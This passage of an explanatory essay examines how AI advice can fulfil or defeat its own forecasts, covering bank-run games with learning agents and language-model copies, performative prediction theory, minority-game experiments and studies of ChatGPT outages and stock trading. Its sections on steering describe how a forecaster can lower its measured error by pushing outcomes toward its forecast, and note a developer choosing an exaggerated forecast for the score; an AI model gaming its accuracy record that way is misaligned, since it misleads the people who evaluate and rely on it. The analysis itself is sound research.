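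The programs' behavior also depends on how they are configured. Yang found that programs that reacted more strongly to recent results attacked only above about 40, and that programs that stopped experimenting very early hardly ever attacked. Anand and colleagues changed how losses arrived in the fund. The average payoff from staying followed the same formula, but the fund defaulted with probability 1 − θ and then paid nothing. The Q-learning investors now withdrew even at many values of θ where staying was better regardless of what others did. A few zero payoffs lowered a program's estimate of the payoff from staying, and once it stopped staying, it had little chance to correct that estimate. When investors got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, they switched from withdrawing to staying at a θ about 20 percentage points lower.

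Yang tested public signals, although neither set of programs had a chatbot to follow. When the programs saw a public and a private signal of equal quality, they responded more strongly to the public one, as Morris and Shin's model predicts. When they saw only a public signal, their cutoffs varied more between simulations than with private signals. In experiments by Heinemann and colleagues, however, public information made human players more predictable.

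Yang also gave the programs sunspots, which were random numbers unrelated to the currency. When the sunspot was public, both programs attacked whatever the number was. Yang interprets this as coordination on irrelevant news, but programs that were using the number would have attacked after some numbers and held back after others. Since θ averaged 50 in these simulations and an attack cost 18, attacking every time was profitable as long as the other program did it too.

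### Thirty copies of one language model

Language models reason about the game instead of learning from repeated payoffs, so they are closer to what people consult. Anand and colleagues also ran their fund with 30 copies of R1, a 2025 model from DeepSeek. They gave every copy the same prompt and set the temperature to zero to make the answers as uniform as possible.

The copies agreed wherever one action was clearly best, but they split where both a run and no run were equilibria. Their written reasoning shows that some stayed because they assumed the others would choose the outcome that paid everybody most. Others withdrew because they assumed that everyone would play safe, or that each investor was equally likely to stay or withdraw. Tiny numerical differences between the copies' computations were apparently enough to change which assumption they made.

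In this experiment, the model's answers were least uniform in the cases where a uniform answer would have decided the outcome. Thousands of people who ask the same model about a shaky fund may therefore get different answers, so using the same model is not enough by itself to coordinate them. A published recommendation, or a chatbot that reliably favors one answer, could still do so.

The copies reasoned more alike when each received a slightly wrong private signal about θ instead of the true value. All 30 looked for a cutoff, as in a global game, and expected the others to do the same. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 withdrew, but this time the split came from their different signals. More copies also stayed when the prompt described an abstract choice between A and B than when it mentioned a fund and money. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious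 about financial risk.

### What faster investors change

Danielsson and Uthemann ask what happens when some investors use AI and others don't. Their paper is purely theoretical, and all its investors, human and AI, are fully rational. In their model, staying costs c and returns b if there is no crisis, so the cutoff for a run is c/b. In the fund example, c is the 1 that an investor gives up by not withdrawing and b is 1.5, which gives the cutoff of two thirds found above.

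More accurate private information does not move this cutoff. It only makes the change more abrupt, so that nearly everyone runs just below the cutoff and nearly everyone stays just above it. Speed does move it. If a share μ of investors use AI and always get their money out in time, while human investors succeed only with probability p, the cutoff becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose p is 0.8. If no investors use AI, the cutoff is about 0.53, so the fund that fails at 60% withdrawals is safe. If half of them use AI, the cutoff reaches 0.6, and any further adoption causes a run on the fund even though its finances have not changed. AI makes the fund more fragile because the same number of frightened investors can take out more money.

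The effect depends entirely on the assumption about speed. If people can withdraw as reliably as AI systems can, p is 1 and the share of AI investors drops out of the formula. That may already be nearly true for people with a banking app, but probably not for people trying to sell shares during a crash.

### People who know that others may ask an AI

All of these models assume that people have some idea of what the others will do. In practice, someone may know only that others are asking a chatbot, without knowing which one or what it said. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this at the University of Bonn with a *weakest-link game*. Four players each have 20 hours to divide between a private project and a shared one. A player who puts g hours into the shared project earns

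20 − g + 1.6 × (the smallest number of hours anyone put in)

If all four put in 20 hours, each earns 32. If all put in none, each earns 20. Any number of hours is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because hours above the group's minimum are wasted and working fewer lowers the minimum for everyone, including oneself.

The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half knew that no one in their group could use it, and the other half were told that some group members might be using it. The researchers had predicted that possible AI use by others would raise effort, because an AI should identify 20 hours as the level at which everyone does best. Instead, effort averaged 10.4 hours when others might be using AI, about 18% less than the 12.6 hours when no one could.

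The main change was in what people expected of each other. They predicted that the others would put in 9.4 hours on average instead of 11.4. When asked how many hours they would put in for each possible minimum among the other three, about 85% in both groups chose more hours as that minimum rose. So people were just as willing to match others, but expected the others to put in fewer hours. The result goes against the researchers' prediction and comes from one experiment with a single round of play, so the experiment needs repeating.

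Whether their pessimism was reasonable depended on which chatbot the others asked. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 0 hours in 81 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours in 95. Players would earn 32 each if they all followed Gemini's usual advice, and 20 each if they all followed ChatGPT's. Either way, each player would find that the advice had been right. But if three players followed Gemini and one followed ChatGPT, the three would earn nothing and the fourth would earn 20.

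## How being followed changes a forecast's measured accuracy

To see what followers do to an adviser's record, suppose they always pull the outcome toward the forecast by the same proportion. Let F be the fundamental, ŷ the published forecast and y the outcome:

y = (1 − ε)F + εŷ

The *feedback strength* ε is how far the outcome moves toward the forecast per unit of forecast. If ε is 0, people's reactions make no difference and the outcome equals the fundamental. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast gives

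ŷ − y = (1 − ε)(ŷ − F)

The measured error is therefore the true error multiplied by 1 − ε. If a share is worth 100 and a chatbot forecasts 110, the true error is 10 and the measured error is 10(1 − ε).

| Feedback strength ε | Outcome | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 95 | 15 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 108 | 2 |
| 1 | 110 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 115 | −5 |

At ε = 1, forecasts of 50 or 500 would also have been exactly right. When ε is above 1, the outcome overshoots the forecast, so a forecast that was too high looks too low.

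Being followed distorts comparisons between advisers even more. Suppose ε is 0.8 and a rival with no followers correctly forecasts the fundamental value of 100, while the chatbot forecasts 110. The chatbot's followers push the price to 108, so the rival's measured error is 8 and the chatbot's is 2. A ranking by measured accuracy therefore puts the chatbot first, although the rival was right about the share's fundamental value and the chatbot was wrong.

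The formula leaves out any effect of publicity itself, since it implies that a forecast equal to F changes nothing. The restaurant that gained half a point of market share for every point in its forecast would have drawn more diners even from a forecast of 20%, its original share.

### Forecasters paid for accuracy

Peter Heemeijer and colleagues built laboratory markets that follow this formula, apart from a little random noise. In each market, six people forecast the price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast determined the price. The fundamental was 60. In one version ε was 20/21, or about 0.95, as when investors buy what they expect to rise. In the other it was −20/21, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down.

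If the average forecast is 81, the price is 80 in the first market and 40 in the second. Each participant earned 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing for an error above 7. If six participants all forecast 81, each would earn about 1,273 points in the first market, even though their forecast is 21 away from the fundamental. In the second market, they would earn nothing.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared the human results with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents. With negative feedback, people usually reached 60 within ten rounds and GPT-4 agents within 10 to 15, provided the agents could see at least three of their own earlier answers. With positive feedback, some human groups were still fluctuating at the end. GPT-4 agents quickly settled on a price slightly above 60, where their forecasts were nearly perfect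 and they had little reason to move.

Newer models can work out the fundamental price and still stop forecasting it. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 models in a similar market with positive feedback, where the price also depended on forecasts of the next price. Five of the models produced bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three rounds. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, forecast the fundamental price of 60 or very close to it when all six forecasters were copies of the same model. But when the researchers put a single copy of either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini with five copies of the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B, it started at 60, scored badly, and switched to following the trend.

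Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 535 points a round this way, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it, and its forecasts made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini earned 320 and dampened them. Saxena and colleagues also ran a market of six different models 50 times. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the models produced bubbles on their own.

### Stable and optimal models

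Performative prediction extends the one-number example to models that make many predictions about many people. Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic started the field with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner in a 2020 paper. Its central concept is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. In their example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

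A *stable* model is the best available model for the data its own use produces. An *optimal* model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data its own use would produce. A simplified version of the paper's coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each percentage point in the forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points.

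The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is overconfident, because it raises the chance of heads only to 76.7%, yet its average squared error is lower, at about 0.183. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overconfidence adds. A developer who cared only about the score would therefore choose the exaggerated forecast.

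In practice, developers would have trouble finding the optimal model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that developers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produced, but to check whether it is optimal, they would need to know how people would have reacted to every other model.

### Learning and steering

There are two ways to get a low measured error. A forecaster can find out more about the world, or can change the world to fit the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning* and *steering*, and separate them with an identity:

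measured risk = risk on the existing data + (risk on the new data − risk on the existing data)

"Risk" here means average error. The first term reflects learning, and the bracket is the change due to steering. In the share example with ε = 0.8, the chatbot's squared error would have been 100 if nobody had followed it, and was in fact 4:

4 = 100 + (4 − 100)

Steering cut the chatbot's squared error from 100 to 4. An analyst without followers who forecasts 98 for a share that stays at 100 also has a squared error of 4, all of it due to learning. With ε = −0.5, the same chatbot's squared error is 225 = 100 + (225 − 100), so people's reactions more than double it.

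The result depends on which data count as "existing". Suppose the chatbot also forecast 110 yesterday, and the evaluator uses yesterday's price of 108 as the baseline. The sum becomes 4 = 4 + (4 − 4), so steering seems to have contributed nothing. To find the 96, the evaluator has to know or estimate what the price would have been with no followers.

### Why retraining is slow to find the truth

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on recent outcomes. In the share example, the simplest way to retrain is to use the last outcome as the next forecast. With ε = 0.8, a forecast of 110 gives an outcome of 108, and the next two rounds give 106.4 and 105.12. Each round multiplies the true error by ε, because retraining removes only the part of the error that appears as a gap between the forecast and the outcome. The true error halves in about three rounds at ε = 0.8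 and about 14 at ε = 0.95, and it never shrinks at ε = 1.

If the fundamental keeps moving, the forecast never catches up. Suppose F rises by 1 each round and ε is 0.8. The retrained forecast ends up 5 below the fundamental, but its measured error is only 1. Without any followers, the same method would stay 1 behind and its measured error would also be 1, so no one could tell the two cases apart from their error records.

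The 2020 paper proved a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The ε in this condition is *sensitivity*, a related measure that limits how far the distribution of data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. It ignores the direction of the movement, so it is never negative. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure as the parameters change, so a high γ means that the best model stands out clearly. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error measure. With squared error in the share example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the feedback strength lies between −1 and 1. By the theorem, the distance remaining after each round is at most εβ/γ times the distance before it, and in this example εβ/γ is the factor of 0.8 found above.

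With negative feedback, the retrained forecast jumps from one side of 100 to the other. At ε = −0.5 it goes from 110 to 95 to 102.5, and soon settles near 100. At ε = −1 it alternates between 110 and 90 forever.

The theorem assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way. That may be wrong for advice, since a good record attracts followers. If ε rises as the measured error falls, the forecast can get stuck far from the fundamental.

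### Options that nobody tries

In the share example with ε below 1, every outcome still reveals something about the fundamental. But when advice determines which option people try, the record contains nothing about the other options. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, everyone's beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about options nobody has tried.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 theoretical paper in *Strategy Science*, applies the concept to firms that leave their strategy to AI. Each firm's AI agent chooses from a huge catalog of business models, predicts the results, and learns only from the model it chose. The paper generously assumes that one of the theories each agent considers correctly describes what its firm will observe. It proves that the market eventually reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium, where every agent predicts the results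 of its own choices almost perfectly.

In an example with two firms, each can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. Each agent initially expects a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 and 778 from producing 30. Both therefore produce 22.5 and earn about 1,013, and further experience confirms that this is a good choice. A firm that switched to 30 on its own would earn 1,125, but neither agent ever produces 30, so both keep the estimate of 778.

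The firms benefit from this mistake. If both switched to 30, each would earn only 900, so their ignorance has the same effect as an agreement to restrict output. But the trap depends on the starting beliefs, which the paper uses for illustration. Agents that sometimes tried other options at random would discover that they could earn 1,125.

A chatbot's advice can create the same gap. If it tells all of a fund's investors to withdraw and the fund fails, the warning looks correct, but there is no record of what would have happened if it had told them to stay. More data would not fill the gap if the chatbot kept telling everyone to withdraw.

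### Reflexivity and the option formula

Unlike the linear formula, Soros's *reflexivity* allows the fundamental to move along with the price. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he described how conglomerates in the 1960s used their highly valued shares to buy other companies. This raised their earnings per share, which seemed to justify the high valuations until the boom collapsed. An evaluator who expected the price to fall back to an unchanged fundamental would have misread the early years of such a boom.

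The best-documented case of a financial theory that influenced its own accuracy is the Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973. It prices *options*, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on or before a certain date. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which also opened in 1973. They concluded that prices came to fit the formula only after it was published, because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage. A trader who saw an option priced above the formula's value could sell it and offset the risk by trading the share, and such sales pushed the option's price down toward that value.

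The fit got worse after the crash of October 19, 1987, when options that pay out in a steep fall became persistently more expensive than the formula implied. The formula may have contributed to the crash. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use this case as their main example of hedging that undermines the model behind it. Many institutions were following a strategy, derived from option theory, of selling as prices fell. Their selling pushed prices down further, but the formula assumes that prices move smoothly whatever its users do.

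Researchers still dispute how much of the good fit before 1987 was self-fulfilling. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared modern option prices with nineteenth-century ones and found qualitatively the same patterns, including the tendency that reappeared after the crash. The general level of prices did move much closer to the models' predictions, but much of that change came as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Cheaper and more competitive trading could explain it without any influence from the formula.

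Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie rejects as "crude" the idea that any formula could have come true with enough authority behind it. If a formula had set option prices far out of line with the shares, traders who ignored it could have made money by trading against those who used it. Black–Scholes looks like a case where ε was above 0 but well below 1, and where large-scale use of the formula eventually changed the sign.

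### Forecasts that defeat themselves

On roads and in other crowded places, ε is usually negative. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert after an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system recommends a small country road as the fastest route, and so many drivers take it that it becomes slower than the main road. With ε = −0.5, the system's measured error is 1.5 times its true error, so an evaluator would underestimate how good its traffic information is.

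Retraining on yesterday's outcome can make a forecast that people act on wrong every day. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two people who can come at noon or at one, and each wants to come when the other doesn't. The forecast is that both will come at noon, so both come at one. The next day's forecast is that both will come at one, so both come at noon. Forecasting the average of past days doesn't help, because half the time both come at noon and half the time neither does. A correct forecast would have one person at each time.

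Their remedy is to correct the forecast by a chosen fraction α of the last error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast)

If reactions are linear and the outcome has no other noise, the best choice is α = 1/(1 − ε). At ε = −1 this means correcting by half the error, so after a forecast of 110 and an outcome of 90, the next forecast is exactly 100. The rule also works for positive feedback, but at ε = 0.8 the forecaster must change the forecast by five times the visible error. This magnifies any random disturbance in the outcome fivefold and requires a good estimate of ε.

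Geiger and colleagues tried the rule in a campus cafeteria with about 400 visitors a day. A web app forecast the length of the queue, using their rule for 35 days and the average of all past days for another 35. The mean squared error was 69.6 with their rule and 74.3 with the average. Only 15 to 45 people a day used the app, so its forecasts probably had little effect on the queue. Their rule may have been more accurate just because it adapted faster when people's habits changed.

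Their model also shows why similar users are a problem. ε depends on how much crowding changes an option's appeal, divided by how widely people's preferences vary. If preferences vary half as much, ε doubles, because more people switch at the same point. Copies of one AI model may have almost identical preferences. This would fit the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where nearly all the agents avoided the recommended road once warned that it would be busy.

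In the *minority game*, a minimal model of the problem, an odd number of players each choose A or B, and those on the less crowded side win. It grew out of W. Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, about a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't full. If everyone trusts a forecast that the bar will be quiet, they will all go and the forecast will be wrong.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 AI agents play the game for 100 rounds and analyzed the last 50. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every agent saw which side had won each of the last three rounds. At most five of the 11 could win a round. Winners gained a point and losers lost one, so the average score had to be negative.

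| Number of Pro agents | Pro, points per round | Flash-Lite, points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

A single Pro agent did better than the others, although the difference is small enough to be noise. Six Pro agents did much worse than the five Flash-Lite agents they played against. When six of 11 players act on the same forecast of which side will be less crowded, they make that side the more crowded one, so the forecast is wrong however good the reasoning behind it. Chong and colleagues calculate that the Pro agents could have beaten the Flash-Lite agents by 0.36 points, instead of losing by 0.33, if they had divided themselves between the two sides.

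This was a small pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs per setting. It doesn't show that the Pro agents were good at predicting the crowd, because any six agents that shared a rule would have lost in much the same way. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number to help it act differently from its copies. With six Pro agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still lost to the Flash-Lite agents, and few choices seemed to depend on the number.

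### What decides the sign of ε

Whether a forecast fulfills or defeats itself depends first on what it predicts. If a chatbot recommends a bar as lively and a road as quiet, the people who follow its advice make the bar livelier and the road less quiet. The forecast about the bar becomes more accurate, while the one about the road becomes less accurate. Strategic complementarity tends to make ε positive, and congestion tends to make it negative.

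The effect on accuracy also depends on who acts on the forecast and what they want. The bank that charged risky applicants more interest made its forecasts of default more likely to come true. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, which makes graduation more likely. The districts want their forecasts of failure to be wrong, and a low accuracy score may be a sign that the help worked.

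The sign of ε can change over time when different groups react at different speeds. A forecast of rising house prices may bring in buyers within weeks, which raises prices. It may also lead builders to add homes over the following years, which lowers prices. An evaluator could therefore find a positive ε after six months and a negative one after five years.

Negative feedback limits itself. When drivers keep getting stuck on the recommended road, they stop trusting the recommendation, and the road clears. Positive feedback lacks this limit because investors whose adviser keeps being right have no such reason to leave, and each new follower makes the next forecast look better.

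## Investment advice and stock prices

A chatbot's recommendation to buy a share fulfills itself only if users buy the share, their orders push the price up, and the price is still higher when someone checks whether the advice was right. Other investors can prevent this by selling to these users as soon as the price exceeds what they think the share is worth. There is now good evidence that people trade on AI advice, but the evidence about how this affects prices is more disputed.

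### From an answer to an order

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees a hypothetical pension balance to divide among eleven products. The participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices. About 81% did, and nearly all of these moved toward the recommendation, on average about halfway. The final portfolios reflected 37% of the difference between the two recommendations, so if one had put 10 percentage points more into shares than the other, its recipients would have ended up with about 3.7 points more. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. People may behave differently when their own savings are at stake.

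*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied real trades by customers of a US wealth-management platform. In November 2024, the platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, and its records link customers' questions and the assistant's answers to their later trades. Customers started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could separate its effect from general trends. The assistant raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. Because these customers were better diversified, they gave up 0.43 percentage points less in expected return for the risk they took.

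*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that customers acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. Some of these customers would have bought the same thing anyway, but a change in the assistant's instructions gives better evidence that the advice mattered. In December 2025, the platform began encouraging the assistant to name specific investments, and the share of answers that explicitly recommended buying one rose from 18% to 33%. When the platform reversed the change in January, the share fell to 6%. Funds' share of customers' purchases rose by 8 percentage points while the instruction was in force and fell by 8 percentage points afterwards.

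Vanguard's VTI, a fund that holds nearly the whole US stock market, received 54% of the recommendations. People follow this advice, but it is not self-fulfilling in any important way, because VTI has low fees and is diversified however many people buy it. Its price can't move far from the value of its holdings, since dealers can exchange VTI shares for the underlying shares and profit from any gap. The fund also spreads new money across thousands of companies in proportion to their size, so it does little to favor any one of them. If enough savers followed the same advice, they might raise share prices in general, but one platform has too few customers to show whether that would happen.

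Models give quite different advice when asked to pick stocks. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily recommendations from several models. The portfolios were undiversified and leaned toward large companies whose shares had been rising. The models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies got. Such recommendations could in principle push up the prices of the recommended stocks.

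Users also shape the answers they get. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found that people can prompt a chatbot to validate what they already want to believe. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers' characteristics. That study covered more than 1.7 million stock questions on one of China's largest AI platforms, according to HEC Paris. Two investors with opposite hopes for the same share may therefore get opposite advice, and their orders would cancel out.

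### How orders move a price, and when arbitrage stops them

The price effect of a given set of orders depends on who trades against them. Suppose a chatbot forecasts a price of ŷ for a share, and its followers buy more the further the current price p is below ŷ. Their net purchases are a(ŷ − p). *Arbitrageurs*, who trade to profit from gaps between prices and fundamentals, know the fundamental F and buy b(F − p). When p is above F this is negative, which means they sell. The price settles where the two amounts cancel:

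a(ŷ − p) + b(F − p) = 0

p = [b/(a + b)] × F + [a/(a + b)] × ŷ

The feedback strength ε is therefore a/(a + b), the fraction of the combined response to a change in price that comes from followers. In the earlier example of a share worth 100 and a forecast of 110, ε was 0.8, so arbitrageurs respond a quarter as strongly as followers. If they respond nine times as strongly as followers, ε is 0.1 and the price rises only to 101.

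If a share rises only to 101, a forecast of 110 looks badly wrong, but a "buy" recommendation looks right. Even very weak feedback can therefore make a recommendation look better when it is graded only on direction. Suppose a share's daily price changes are random, equally likely to be up or down, with a standard deviation of about 2%, and followers' buying adds 0.2% on the day of the recommendation. "Buy" is then right 54% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody would notice this for a single share, but over several thousand recommendations it would look like skill.

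Followers may gain nothing from the price rise. If their purchases gradually move the price from 100 to 101, they pay about 100.50 on average. Once they lose interest, arbitrageurs bring the price back to 100, so a recommendation that looked right after a day looks worthless after a month. The average follower who still holds the share has lost about 0.50. A price move that follows advice and later disappears is called a *reversal*.

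Arbitrage can fail even when every professional agrees that the price is wrong. Someone who borrows a share and sells it at 105, expecting it to fall to 100, loses money if followers first push it to 115, and may have to close the position before it pays off. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) applies an older theory of this risk to chatbots. If investors make unrelated mistakes about many shares, an arbitrageur can bet against all of them, and gains on some will offset losses on others. If one chatbot causes the mistakes, the bets are likely to lose money together, so arbitrageurs will make fewer of them. In the formula, b falls and ε rises. Short-term traders might even buy alongside the followers if they expect to sell to later followers, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

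Arbitrage should work best for large companies, whose shares are cheap to borrow and whose value many professionals estimate. It should work worst for small companies with little news, because nobody can be sure that the chatbot is wrong about them.

### Twenty-one ChatGPT outages

Xiaoxue He lists regulators' warnings about AI herding from the European Securities and Markets Authority in 2023, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund in 2024, and the Bank of England in 2025. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board raised the concern that institutions with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). These warnings were mostly about what could happen, whereas Xiaoxue He's study is one of the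 first to look for herding in actual share prices.

If ChatGPT makes investors act alike, they should act less alike when it is down. The study therefore uses 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The outages lasted 16 to 390 minutes, and the study divides each one into five-minute windows. It compares trading in each window with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. The sample has about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks that ordinary investors trade actively.

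The *t-value* in the table is the estimated change divided by its standard error. An absolute value above about 2 is significant at the 5% level, and one between about 1.65 and 2 is significant only at the weaker 10% level.

| Measure | Change during outages | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investors' trading volume | −5.6% | −2.30 |
| Number of their trades | −6.3% | −2.40 |
| One-sidedness of their orders | +1.6% | 1.36 |
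| Swings between net buying and net selling | +1.3% | 2.92 |
| Price impact of a trade | −15% | −2.03 |
| Effective spread (a cost of trading) | −4.4% | −2.17 |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% | −4.02 |
| Industry-level volatility | −20.6% | −4.79 |
| Market-level volatility | −27.5% | −2.92 |

Share prices also moved together less during outages. The strongest common movement across the market explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 17.0% at normal times. A second measure, which tracks how closely each stock followed its industry and the market, also fell, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level. Measures of disagreement among investors rose significantly, though they are based on unusual trading volume rather than on anything investors said.

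Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT turns scattered individual mistakes into market-wide risk. The findings on volatility and co-movement fit this account, but those on orders fit it less well. If ChatGPT were sending everyone to one side of the market, orders should have become less one-sided during outages. They became slightly more one-sided, though not significantly. ChatGPT seems to have made the balance of orders steadier, which is weaker evidence of coordination. Common movement across the market explained 3.2% of the variation in ordinary investors' orders at normal times and 3.0% during outages, a difference that could easily be chance.

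It is also hard to see how a 5.6% drop in ordinary investors' trading could reduce market-level volatility by more than a quarter. Professionals who use ChatGPT may also have traded less, or some of the outages may have happened to fall at quiet times. All the stocks share the same market conditions during an outage, so the 1.56 million observations come from only 21 separate events. When the study dated each outage one day earlier as a check, the number of trades fell by 3.6%. That drop was not significant, but it was more than half the size of the effect found for the real outages.

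### Selling reverses, buying does not

Falling volatility alone can't show whether ChatGPT was spreading mistakes or information, because both move prices. Xiaoxue He therefore tested whether the price moves lasted. At normal times, after ordinary investors sold heavily, prices fell slightly further over the next 15 minutes and then rose over three to five days. If every order in a five-minute window was a sale, the estimates imply that the price would be about 0.01% lower five minutes later and about 0.2% higher after three days. Investors seem to have sold too much, and the price then recovered.

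This pattern disappeared during outages, but the outage effects on selling are significant only at the 10% level for most horizons up to three days, and are not significant at five days. Two other results are stronger. The three-day effect has a t-value of 2.79 for the part of selling that recent orders and returns don't predict, and the outage effect is significantly weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. Xiaoxue He attributes this weaker effect to ChatGPT having more information to draw on for these companies and giving users less uniform answers.

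Prices rose slightly after ordinary investors bought, and the increases had not reversed five days later. This matters for self-fulfilling advice because a "buy" recommendation can fulfill itself only if people buy. The increases may reflect good information, or buying pressure that takes more than five days to fade.

Purchases made during ChatGPT outages did significantly worse over the next three days than purchases made at normal times (t = −2.79), although the paper reports no significant outage effect for purchases. This suggests that access to ChatGPT improved buying decisions. The estimate is one of fourteen, so it could be a fluke, but it is further from zero than any of the seven for total selling.

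Xiaoxue He acknowledges that the data don't include users' questions or ChatGPT's answers, or show who placed which trade. The results also may not apply to stocks that ordinary investors rarely trade. Some users probably switched to another chatbot during the outages, which would make the estimates too small. A 2026 study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic can deal with switching better because it includes outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025 and treats outages at several providers as a separate group. LeCompte (2026) writes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* that the three researchers focus on outages that coincided with company news and ask whether AI use is removing known patterns in how share prices react to such news.

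### The case for better information

An earlier outage study reached a more favorable conclusion from similar facts. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume, price impact and return variance all fell when ChatGPT was down, and interpreted this as a loss of informed trading. Dealers who quote prices to the public lose money to customers who know more than they do, so they protect themselves with wider spreads and faster price changes. If ChatGPT makes customers better informed, an outage should make trading cheaper and prices less volatile. An outage should have the same effects if ChatGPT causes mistaken herding.

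Two of their other findings favor the information account. The drop in volume was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, and for companies with more frequently trading institutions among their owners. Trading with AI assistance also made share prices more informative in the long run, which is hard to explain if the main effect is overreaction. Ecker and colleagues likewise found that AI use went together with more informed trading and lower liquidity, meaning trading became more expensive.

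A study by the accounting professor Xiumin Martin and co-authors comes closer to showing that the content of AI answers affects trades. It examined trading around companies' quarterly earnings calls, when investors have a lot to read and little time. Koziatek (2025) reports in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* that ordinary investors' trades began to match an AI reading of the calls after ChatGPT's release, and that the match almost vanished during outages. Their trades also came to resemble those of large institutions. If those institutions were reading the calls correctly, ChatGPT was synchronizing its users' trades by helping them reach the same correct conclusion.

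Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT also provides evidence against a simple account in which the chatbot makes investors herd. Xiaoxue He reports that Even-Tov and colleagues found the ban raised the correlation across investors' holdings and made their portfolios more volatile, without changing their risk-adjusted performance. Investors apparently became less diversified without the chatbot, which fits Baldinger's results on index funds.

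Both accounts may be right at different levels of adoption. In the theoretical model in Jiawei Wang's *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, AI can both add information to people's orders and make their errors more alike. Market efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls, because early users add new information and later ones mostly repeat it. In the paper's data, prices took longer to absorb information during outages. Companies more exposed to ChatGPT had larger efficiency gains after its launch, and the gains peaked about 10.5 months later, in the fall of 2023. Xiaoxue He's study includes outages from before and after that peak. However, the timing of the peak doesn't isolate the effect of adoption, since the models and their competitors also changed during those months.

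Where people use AI also seems to matter. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written posts on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, and on r/WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum. On Seeking Alpha, AI content helped prices absorb information. On r/WallStreetBets, people turned to AI when ordinary investors were already buying heavily, and the posts encouraged more uninformed trading.

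### Markets made up of AI traders

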